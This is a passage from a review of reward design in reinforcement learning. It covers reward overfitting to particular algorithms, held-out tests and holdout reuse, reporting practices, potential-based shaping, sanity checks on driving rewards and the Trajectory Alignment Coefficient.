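Eimer and colleagues wrote about tuning hyperparameters, as did Adkins, Bowling and White in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Patterson and colleagues wrote a more general guide to reinforcement-learning experiments that covers hyperparameters too. Much of their advice also applies to rewards.

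The simplest rule is to use different seeds for tuning and testing. Eimer and colleagues found that their tuned settings often did much worse on new seeds. They point out that a comparison is unfair if a paper reports results for its own method on the tuning seeds but for the baselines on new ones. Keeping the two sets apart takes almost no work. For example, *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes adding 100,000 to the seed numbers during tuning so that they never overlap with those used for the final results. The same method works for tuning rewards, though it protects only against results that depend on lucky seeds.

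Patterson and colleagues recommend two stages. In the first, the researcher runs every candidate setting and checks whether the best one lies at the edge of the range she tried. If it does, she extends the range. For example, if the best contact bonus for the robot arm is the smallest of five values, an even smaller one might be better. In the second stage, she reruns the best setting to get the final result.

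Patterson and colleagues also recommend giving every agent the same number of time steps instead of the same number of episodes. A reward that encourages the arm to hover can produce long episodes, so with equal episode counts its agents would get more experience. When the discount factor is a training choice instead of part of the task, they advise scoring agents without discounting. Otherwise, the two PPO columns at different values of γ would measure different things.

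Adkins and colleagues measure how much an algorithm depends on tuning its hyperparameters separately for each environment. If we replace environments with learning contexts and hyperparameter settings with rewards, their formula becomes

Φ = (average over contexts of the best score in each) − (best average score of any single reward)

In the robot designer's table, using the new seeds for her own context, the best scores in the three contexts are 84, 70 and 66, which average 73.3. The best single reward, version 12, averages 71, so Φ is 2.3 points. The designer's choice, version 20, averages only 58, which is 13 points below version 12. That is a large loss, but the task doesn't need a different reward for each learner, because version 12 comes close to the best score in all three contexts. If Φ had been 20, no reward in the table would have worked well in all three, and she would have had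 more reason to retune for each learner.

Scores in different environments can differ by orders of magnitude, so Adkins and colleagues first rescale them. In each environment, the 5th percentile of all observed scores becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. The success rates in the table already share a scale, so they don't need this step.

Adkins and colleagues used their measure to test PPO and six variants that rescale some of its inputs or internal estimates. People often claim that this rescaling makes tuning easier. They tried 625 settings in five simulated movement tasks, with 200 runs of each. No variant clearly improved the best scores while depending less on tuning. Three improved the best scores but depended more on tuning, and for two of these the dependence grew more than the scores did. A more elaborate reward format might have the same effect, since extra weights allow better results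 in each context but also give people more to retune.

A companion measure counts how many hyperparameters someone must tune for each environment to get 95% of the score they would get by tuning all of them. For rewards, it would count the weights that need retuning for a new learner. This count could be well below the total number of weights, because in Dierkes and colleagues' experiments on Lunar Lander, the best weight for distance changed a lot with the hyperparameters but the best weight for tilting hardly did.

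Adkins and colleagues note that someone could make an algorithm look less sensitive by including easy environments in which every setting does well. The same is true of a reward study. If the designer added three contexts in which every reward succeeds 95% of the time, Φ and version 20's average shortfall would both halve.

These methods need two changes when a study tunes the reward. First, the study has to score results with the task metric, because returns from different rewards are not comparable. Adkins and colleagues could use the average return during training because they compared hyperparameter settings, which all train on the same reward in a given environment.

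The second change is to add the plain task metric to the list of candidates and, if possible, a reward that someone else tuned with another algorithm. A researcher can usually search a hyperparameter's numerical range evenly, but the reward versions in a designer's log all descend from one first draft. She also made every edit in response to PPO, so even the best alternative in her log may be overfit to that algorithm.

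### Can a designer reuse the same held-out test?

If the designer sees the SAC results, edits her reward and tests it with SAC again, SAC is no longer a held-out context. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem for fixed datasets with two algorithms that let people reuse held-out data by limiting what they learn from it.

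The first algorithm, Thresholdout, takes a quantity submitted by the analyst, such as a model's accuracy, and compares its average on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, the algorithm reports only that they agree. If they differ, it returns a figure with random noise added. The number of quantities the algorithm can check grows exponentially with the number of held-out examples, n, provided that the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this limit on overfitting as a drawback of the method.

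The second algorithm, SparseValidate, answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether accuracy is above 80%. It relies on most answers being the expected one, because expected answers reveal little. Like the designer's 20 decisions to keep or discard an edit, 20 yes-or-no answers can form about a million different sequences. Only 211 of these contain two or fewer surprises, so a guarantee has far fewer sequences to cover if surprises are that rare.

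*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the same problem for competition leaderboards. Under its method, participants see a new, rounded score only if their submission beats their previous best by a set margin, so they can't build on small gains that come from luck. Blum and Hardt prove guarantees for the method and report that it worked well on real submissions from a Kaggle competition.

It is unclear whether anyone has applied either approach to reward design. Dwork and colleagues mention hyperparameter tuning as a common way to reuse held-out data, and tuning a reward is similar. But obtaining the guarantees for rewards would take a very large number of training runs. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), a Ladder leaderboard with M accounts needs a number of samples that grows roughly as M/ε³ to keep its error within ε. For one account and an error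 of 5 percentage points, that is 8,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. A classifier can label 8,000 images quickly, but each sample for a reward is a training run, and the designer would need another 8,000 runs for every new version.

She also has less need to reuse seeds. New test images are expensive to collect, but a new seed takes no more compute than an old one, because she has to train new agents on each version anyway. She may run out of algorithms, though. Dwork and colleagues' guarantee for Thresholdout requires independent samples from one distribution, and she can't treat PPO, SAC and DDQN that way.

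She can still use the idea of limited feedback. A colleague could run the SAC tests and tell her only whether a new version had improved by at least 10 points, without showing her scores or videos. This comes with no formal guarantee, but she would find it harder to fit the reward to SAC's particular failures.

### What should a paper report?

Readers need to know how much searching produced the published reward. The table shows what the robot designer might report.

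| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Reward versions trained | 20, including 3 with coding errors |
| Source of the first version | Adapted from an earlier reward for grasping, tuned with PPO |
| Contexts used to choose | PPO at γ = 0.99, one size of cube |
| Seeds used to choose | Ten per version, seeds 1 to 10 |
| Seeds for final results | 40 per reward, none used in tuning |
| Held-out contexts | PPO at γ = 0.9; SAC |
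| Work on the SAC baseline | 30 hyperparameter settings; no changes to the reward |

The last row shows that SAC did not get the same treatment as PPO. Eimer and colleagues recommend giving every method the same tuning budget. In their own experiments, one hand-tuned baseline had used 810 runs, while the automatic methods had at most 64. Eimer and colleagues also ask researchers who reuse existing hyperparameters to report where the values came from and how they were tuned. Reporting the same information about a benchmark's reference reward would show which algorithm the reward might favour.

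A held-out context belongs in that row only if it played no part in development. The BIRD researchers ran a similar check on their ranking by removing the tasks they had used for tuning.

A paper can also report the expected best score for each number of trials, as Dodge and colleagues proposed in 2019. Suppose a team trains on five rewards that score 80, 60, 50, 40 and 20. The expected score is 50 for one reward picked at random, 64 for the best of two, 71 for the best of three and 76 for the best of four. If a baseline reached 66 after trying two rewards, comparing it with 64 is fairer than comparing it with 80.

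This calculation treats the trials as interchangeable, which is reasonable when software writes each reward independently of the others. In hand-tuning, each version builds on the earlier ones, so version 20 could not have been tried second. The designer should instead plot the best score so far against the order in which she wrote the versions. In either case, she should also report the best version's score on new seeds.

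*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a broader form of documentation. A Reward Report has six sections, covering the system's basic details, what it optimises, the people and institutions it affects, its implementation, its evaluation and its maintenance. Designers explain how they engineered the reward and, if it combines several terms, how they chose the scaling. They also list any metrics they used for tuning but left out of the reward, and state whether they tried other algorithms. A changelog records later updates and the reasons for them.

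Gilbert and colleagues designed the reports for deployed systems that keep changing, and their main example is Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Questions about how users can contest a decision are not much use in a paper on a simulated robot arm. The template also has no specific question about how many rewards the designers rejected or how the final one performs with other learners. A research team could adapt it by starting the changelog with the first draft of the reward and adding a table of scores by context.

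### How much would this cost?

Testing ten rewards in five contexts, with ten seeds each, takes 500 training runs. Booth and colleagues report that each neural-network agent took between 3 and 11 minutes to train in their gridworld. All 500 runs would take between 25 and 92 hours on one machine training one agent at a time. Repeating every run for a retest would double this. If each run took ten hours, as it might for a complex robot, the first 500 would take nearly seven months on one machine, or about ten days on twenty.

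The designer can avoid a retest by splitting the ten seeds in each context into two groups of five and correlating the groups' average scores. This correlation, r, understates how repeatable the full results are, because averages of five runs are noisier than averages of ten. The standard correction is 2r/(1 + r), which turns a correlation of 0.5 into 0.67. If she used the original ten seeds to choose the winner, she still needs to test it on new ones.

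Using three seeds instead of ten reduces the experiment to 150 runs, or at most about 28 hours in the gridworld. But with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for the difference between two rewards would extend about 23 points either side, compared with about 9 for ten seeds. The interval would still exclude zero for version 20's 28-point gap with SAC, but not for the 18-point gap at γ = 0.9.

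Using two contexts instead of five leaves 200 runs but may miss the learner that the reward fails with. In the simulated hyperparameter studies mentioned earlier, conclusions varied more when researchers tuned on two environments instead of three. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* also reports that conclusions varied even more when the two-environment test was repeated with three seeds per setting instead of 100.

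Shorter training runs save time but favour rewards that help agents learn quickly. Eimer and colleagues found that good hyperparameter settings tended to do well early in training, although individual seeds varied a lot. The same pattern is less safe to assume for rewards, because people often add shaping terms to speed up early learning.

A team that wants to publish one reward is probably better off testing fewer rewards. Testing three rewards in five contexts with ten seeds each also takes 150 runs. The team could compare its final version with the plain task metric and the strongest earlier version. Three rewards are too few for a useful rank correlation, but the comparison would still show whether the final version does worse than either alternative, and by how much.

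Some projects don't need the table. Patterson and colleagues distinguish demonstrations, which show that a system can do something, from scientific studies, which aim to explain how an algorithm behaves. A team that only wants to show its own robot lifting a cube can skip the other contexts. The team needs those contexts if it publishes the reward for others to use or claims that its algorithm is better than another.

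## Which ways of designing rewards reduce the problem?

Most proposals for better reward design help prevent invalid rewards but do little about overfitting. The main exception is to write two rewards, a fixed one that defines the task and another that helps a particular algorithm learn. This makes comparisons between algorithms fairer, although the second reward can still be overfit. The evidence for these proposals is mostly proofs, worked examples and two small user studies. None of it directly tests whether rewards designed in these ways transfer better to new algorithms.

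### Writing the reward twice

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once as part of the problem and once as a hyperparameter of the algorithm. For the robot arm, the task reward could be 1 for lifting the cube and 0 otherwise, and would never change. The training reward could include terms for distance and contact, and the designer could edit it as often as she liked. Knox and colleagues recommend keeping any shaping terms separate from the true reward and reporting the return from each. They consider trial and error appropriate for the shaping terms because these are part of the solution rather than the problem.

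This would settle the dispute between the two hypothetical teams that each tuned a reward for their own algorithm and found that it won. If each algorithm trains on the reward tuned for it, and both teams count how often the arm lifts the cube, both will report 85% for A and 80% for B. Retuning the training reward would make ablations fairer in the same way.

Both algorithms still need a similar amount of tuning. But once the training reward counts as a hyperparameter, readers can ask how many versions of it the team tried for each algorithm, as they would for a learning rate.

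Knox likewise recommends separating the discount factor used for training from the one used for scoring. If a task has a natural end, he would not discount the return used for scoring, because people do not judge outcomes by exponential discounting. The algorithm can still train with γ = 0.99. For a car that acts every 0.1 seconds, this value reduces a reward to 10% of its size after 23 seconds and to 1% after 46, so the discounted return of a ten-minute drive would barely depend on whether the car arrived.

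He also suggests plotting both returns during training to detect overfitting. The plot can reveal a loophole, but it involves only one learner, so it can't detect overfitting as Booth and colleagues define it.

The training reward can also change as the agent improves. With a heavy penalty for collisions, a car that drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and gradually raising it until the agent is learning from the true reward. The designer still has to decide how fast to raise the penalty, and the best schedule may depend on the algorithm.

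The proposal requires someone to write down the task reward, which can be the hardest part. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a task metric and that specifying one is often difficult. For driving, Knox and colleagues list eight kinds of outcome that matter, including progress, collisions, fuel use and the passengers' experience. Standard measures such as miles per collision cover only two of them.

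Without an agreed metric, the designer will probably revise the task reward after watching her agent. By watching, she sometimes learns something about what she wants. But she may also mistake a weakness of PPO for a fault in the task reward and edit the reward to correct it. The task reward, which was supposed to stay fixed, is then fitted to PPO too.

The case for two rewards rests more on reasoning than on experiment. Mania and colleagues came close to using two rewards when they dealt with the walking robot's survival bonus, but only for their own method. Neither Booth and colleagues nor Knox and colleagues tested how often separate rewards would change the conclusions of published comparisons.

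### Shaping that keeps the best policy

Adding shaping terms to the task reward can change which policy is best. For example, the bonus for touching the cube made never lifting the cube the better policy. Jeon, Heim and colleagues also warn in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that naive shaping terms can conflict with the desired behaviour and lead to overfitting if poorly tuned.

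Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids changing the best policy. The designer writes a potential function, Φ, which gives each state a number for how promising it is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The extra rewards over an episode, with the usual discounting, add up to

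[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the next, and later terms cancel in the same way. Only −Φ(s₀) remains if the potential is zero when the episode ends, or if the task never ends and the potential is bounded. The agent cannot influence its starting state, s₀, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

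For the cube, suppose Φ is 1 when the gripper touches the cube and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. The agent receives 0.99 when it first touches the cube, loses 0.01 on every further step of contact, and loses 1 when it lets go. If it holds on forever, the small losses add up to 0.99 after discounting, which cancels the initial gain. The original bonus of 0.1 per step was worth 10 over the same period.

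Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that do not have this form. One was a simulated cyclist that rode in circles to keep collecting reward for progress. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves the converse, that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The guarantee is easy to lose in practice. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the potential must be zero at the end of an episode, even if a time limit ends it. Suppose an episode also ends when the cube falls off the table, and the designer leaves the potential at 1 because the gripper was touching the cube as it fell. The agent then keeps its reward for contact and has a reason to push the cube off.

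Müller and Kudenko use the same condition to explain why subtracting 1 from every reward can change the best policy in a task that ends. The subtraction is equivalent to giving every state a potential of 1/(1 − γ), including the final state, whose potential should be zero.

The shaping formula must also use the learner's discount factor. If the designer tunes at γ = 0.99 and a colleague switches the learner to 0.9 without updating the formula, holding the cube forever is worth 0.90 instead of 0.

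Potential-based shaping keeps the added reward from changing the goal, but it doesn't correct a task reward that was wrong to begin with.

### Why a safe potential can still be overfit

A shaping potential Φ can leave the best policy unchanged and still suit one learner much better than another. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its initial value estimate for every action in state s is higher by Φ(s).

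After the same experience, the shaped agent changes its estimate by

α [ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

The unshaped agent changes its estimate by the same amount, because its higher starting estimates supply the γΦ(s′) and −Φ(s) terms that the other agent gets from its shaping reward. The two agents' estimates in a state always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action, so both agents rank the actions in the same order. With ε-greedy exploration, they behave the same way throughout training.

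For this learner, a potential is just a set of starting estimates, and Wiewiora warns that bad estimates can slow learning. If they start too low, the time needed to find a goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they start high and actions have predictable results, the time grows only polynomially.

Müller and Kudenko show how much the learner's starting estimates matter. Their agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid from one corner to the opposite corner. They used each state's true value under the best policy as the potential, which should give ideal guidance. A best action then earns a shaped reward of 0, and any other action earns less.

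The agent still failed to settle on a good policy within 100,000 steps when its estimates started at 1 or −1. As with shifted rewards, high starting estimates can make the agent try everything, and low ones can make it repeat whatever it tried first. Starting at 0 worked quickly, but the agent's performance took much longer to stabilise. Moving the starting estimates 0.01 from zero, in what Müller and Kudenko call the pessimistic direction, solved the stability problem.

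One proposal is to add a constant to the potential to make up for unsuitable starting estimates. This is useful with neural networks, whose starting estimates are hard to set. But the designer calculates the constant from a particular learner's estimates, so the corrected potential is fitted to that learner. The potential at the end of an episode must still be zero, so a large constant can also make ending the episode seem very good or very bad, wherever it ends.

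The effect of a potential also depends on the discount factor, γ. Suppose the potential is the number of centimetres the gripper has advanced towards the cube, and it has already advanced 50. At γ = 0.99, moving 1 centimetre closer earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 51 − 50, or about 0.5. At γ = 0.9, it earns 0.9 × 51 − 50, or −4.1. The best policy is still to approach the cube, but early in training the reward discourages small steps in the right direction.

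Wiewiora's result covers Q-learning and related methods that store their estimates in a table. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls its conditions unrealistically strict. The paper cites earlier findings that, for agents with ε-greedy exploration, the benefit of shaping depends on how optimistic the starting estimates are compared with the potential. It also cites a proof that some shaping speeds up agents that learn a model of their environment. Changing the algorithm could therefore reverse which of two potentials works better, even though both preserve the best policy, and that would be reward overfitting.

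### Eight checks on a written reward

Knox and colleagues offer eight sanity checks, which designers can mostly apply without training an agent.

| Check | What the designer looks for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of behaving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same |
| Order of preferences | Two outcomes that people would rank one way and the return ranks the other way |
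| Risk tolerance | A higher rate of failure than people would accept |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained agents that increases their return |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but have no effect on the reward |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome |
| Trial and error | Edits that help an agent learn but do not improve the measurement of the task |
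| Incomplete description | No mention of the discount factor, the time step or when episodes end |

Failing any of the first four checks reveals a fault in the reward, while failing one of the others is a warning.

Knox illustrates the check on preferences with a car that receives 1 for each stretch of road it covers and −1 for a crash. A drive that covers four stretches and then crashes returns 3, while staying parked returns 0. The reward therefore ranks the crash higher, a preference almost nobody would share. Raising the crash penalty to 5 lowers the drive's return to −1. But a crash after six stretches would still return 1, so the designer also has to check the longest trip the car might make.

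The risk check uses uncertain outcomes. Isele and colleagues' reward for crossing intersections gives 1 for reaching the far side and −10 for a collision. If we ignore the small penalty for each step, a car that never moves gets 0, and a car that crashes with probability q gets (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q on average. This average is positive when q is below 1/11, so the reward ranks a car that crashes on one crossing in 12 above a car that never moves.

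Knox and colleagues could make these calculations for nine published driving rewards. Seven gave a higher return for crashing halfway to the destination than for staying parked. None of the nine required the car to drive more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the US. The strictest reward would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as the researchers estimate for those teenagers. The estimate is rough, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

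These checks are good at finding invalid rewards. They may also reduce overfitting indirectly, since a designer who corrects her reward by comparing a crash with a parked car is not adjusting it in response to PPO's failures. But a reward such as the sparse one for lifting the cube can pass the preference check and still be useless for learning.

Knox and colleagues show that the checks find faults in finished rewards, but did not test whether using them helps designers write better ones. In his slides, Knox says reward design does not yet have best practices. He sketches a procedure in which the designer picks the simplest outcomes that separate success from failure, combines them in a weighted sum, and adjusts the weights until the reward ranks outcomes as people do.

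### Scoring a reward against human rankings

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how closely a reward's ranking matches a person's. A trajectory is a record of one stretch of behaviour, such as a drive. The person ranks several trajectories, or says which of two is better, and the designer calculates the return that the reward gives to each. The coefficient is

(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

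P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ties. The formula is a version of Kendall's rank correlation that allows for ties.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* gives an example with four outcomes for a car.

| Outcome | Return | Rank by return | Rank by a person |
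|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% chance of arriving, 10% chance of crashing | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The four outcomes form six pairs. The reward's ranking differs from the person's on only one pair, the risky drive and staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If the reward were 0 for both a crash and staying parked, those two outcomes would tie. P would then be 4, Q and X₀ would each be 1, and the coefficient would fall to 3/√30, or 0.55.

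Potential-based shaping does not affect the coefficient if the trajectories being compared start from the same state or the same mix of states, because it changes all their returns by the same amount. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant does not affect it either. This is sensible for a measure of whether the reward describes the task, but the coefficient therefore misses some kinds of overfitting. For example, participant P20's factor of 100 probably caused most of the collapse with DDQN but would have left the coefficient unchanged.

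### Does the coefficient help people choose better rewards?

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* reports a test with 11 practitioners in the 4-by-4 Hungry Thirsty grid. They saw 12 trajectories with a ranking that was presented as an expert's but came from the task metric. They then chose between pairs of finished rewards under three conditions. In one they saw only the rewards, in another they also saw each reward's coefficient, and in the third they saw a plot comparing the rankings as well.

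| Information shown | Better reward chosen | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.2 | 11.0 minutes |
| Rewards and coefficient | 93% | 2.0 | 5.6 minutes |
| Rewards, coefficient and plot | 95% | 1.8 | 6.6 minutes |

The improvements in choice and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. The times also exclude ranking the trajectories, which a real expert would have to do.

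To decide which reward in each pair was better, the researchers trained three algorithms on both, with six learning rates, three exploration rates and ten seeds. They averaged the results so that a reward could not score higher just because it suited one setting. This is better evidence about transfer than most studies provide, though all three algorithms were closely related to Q-learning. The test also favoured the coefficient, because the task metric determined both the expert's ranking and the final scores.

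Muslimani and colleagues then tested the coefficient on the harder job of tuning a reward's weights. In their Lunar Lander study, six of the 11 participants saw this score. The researchers trained agents with SAC on each finished reward, using five seeds, and tested them on 125 landing attempts per reward. On average, agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when trained on rewards from the group that saw the coefficient, and in 20% when trained on rewards from the other group. Participants who saw the coefficient also reported about 30% lower workload.

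The difference in landings is large but uncertain. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, and the p-value of 0.042 came from a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The comparison group's average of 20%, with a standard error of 20 points, is consistent with one of its five people writing a reward that always worked and the other four writing rewards that never did. One more success in that group could have removed most of the evidence for a difference.

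### Can a designer overfit to the chosen trajectories?

A high coefficient shows only that the reward agrees with people about the trajectories they compared. In the car example, suppose the designer changes the return for a crash from −50 to −100. The risky drive is now worth −1, so the reward agrees with the person on all six pairs and the coefficient rises to 1. But a drive with a 5% chance of crashing would be worth 4.5, so the reward would rank it above staying parked. If the person would rather stay parked in that case too, the reward is still wrong even though the coefficient is 1.

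The risk grows when the designer has many weights and few comparisons. In the Lunar Lander study, participants adjusted eight weights after seeing 15 pairs of clips. Even if the expert had chosen by tossing a coin, there would have been up to a 60% chance that some set of weights agreed with all 15 choices. With all 148 pairs the expert had labelled, the chance would have been practically zero.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* reports that coefficients calculated from 12 trajectories were highly correlated with those from 1,200. That is reassuring for a reward with four numbers in a small grid, but 12 trajectories may not be enough for a robot arm, which can fail in many more ways.

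The trajectories may also come from a narrow set of learners. In both studies, the researchers collected them from agents trained on several different rewards, which makes the behaviour more varied. But if all the agents use PPO, the trajectories may not include a loophole that only SAC would find.

A designer can at least hold back some comparisons, tune her reward on the rest and then check the coefficient on the held-back ones. This takes far less compute than testing the reward in a held-out learning context because it needs no new training. In the Lunar Lander study, the 133 pairs that participants never saw could have served as the held-back set.

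Muslimani and colleagues also developed Soft-TAC, which replaces the count of agreements with a smooth function so that software can learn a reward by maximising it. In three simulated tasks, its rewards did as well as or better than those learned from preferences by the standard method. Software that maximises the coefficient will exploit gaps in the comparisons more thoroughly than a person would, so it is even more important to hold some comparisons back for testing.

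### Treating the written reward as evidence

With inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the software does not take the written reward literally. It treats the reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, and combines this with what it knows about where she tested the reward. The inference uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | goal) × P(goal)

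The middle term is the probability that a designer with that goal would have written this reward. Researchers usually assume that she tends to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations she has in mind.

For example, participant P23's reward in the Hungry Thirsty study favoured fetching food from 3 steps away but waiting at the water when the food was 9 steps away. Suppose P23 had tested the reward only at 3 steps, and the software compares two possible goals, eating often and avoiding thirst. A designer who wanted the agent to eat often would have been happy with its behaviour at 3 steps, while one who wanted it to avoid thirst would have seen it leave the water and probably changed the reward.

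Suppose the first designer would write this reward with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1. If both goals seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the goal was eating is 0.6/0.7, or about 86%. At 9 steps, the agent could therefore go for food even though the literal reward favours waiting. When the likely goals call for different behaviour, it could also act cautiously or ask the designer.

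This approach targets rewards that are valid where the designer tested them but invalid elsewhere. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for the idea, since many of their participants' rewards were valid only when food and water were close together. The results support the premise that a written reward is imperfect evidence of a goal, but Booth and colleagues did not test whether the inference would have recovered what participants wanted.

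The inference can fail if the real goal isn't on the list of possible goals, or if designers behave differently from how the software models them. Booth and colleagues suggest making the inference account for designers' systematic errors, such as their participants' habit of rating states one at a time, but someone would first have to measure how common each error is.

Overfitting makes it even harder to infer a designer's goal from her reward function. Suppose she subtracts a small amount from every reward because it helps her Q-learning agent explore. Software built on the assumption that she designed the reward for a perfect learner may infer that she wanted the agent to finish quickly. Avoiding this mistake would require knowing which algorithm she used and predicting how it would have behaved under other rewards, which could take a great deal of training.

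A simpler option is to help the designer find where her reward fails. Booth and colleagues describe a tool by He and Dragan (2021) that finds environments in which the reward encourages the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer so that she can revise the reward. The tool might have shown P23 a single grid with the food 9 steps away.

### Should people tune rewards and hyperparameters together?

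Joint tuning searches for the best combination of reward and learner, since a reward suits a particular learner. Booth and colleagues suggested it as an alternative to optimising the reward first, and Dierkes and colleagues' later results mostly support it. It is a sensible choice for a team that wants only one working robot.

But tuning the reward and hyperparameters together can make reward overfitting worse. A reward tuned at one learning rate may also work at others. A joint search varies the learning rate too, so it can select a reward that works only at an unusual one. Anyone who reuses that reward with ordinary settings may get poor results. The team should therefore publish the reward and its hyperparameters as a set and keep the task reward separate for comparisons. To find a reward that others can reuse, the search would have to score each candidate by its average performance across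 several learners, which multiplies the compute needed.

Joint tuning also does nothing to correct a flawed task metric, and it gives the search more ways to exploit one.

Another approach is to give people fewer weights to tune. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* explores constraints as an alternative to some reward terms. Instead of choosing a penalty for pressing the cube into the table, the designer could let the arm do this on at most 1% of steps. The algorithm would then adjust the penalty during training until the arm stayed within the limit. A limit of 1% means the same thing with PPO as with SAC, even if the two algorithms need very different penalties to reach it, so the designer has one less number to fit to her learner. She still has to choose the limit, and the algorithm that adjusts the penalty has its own settings.
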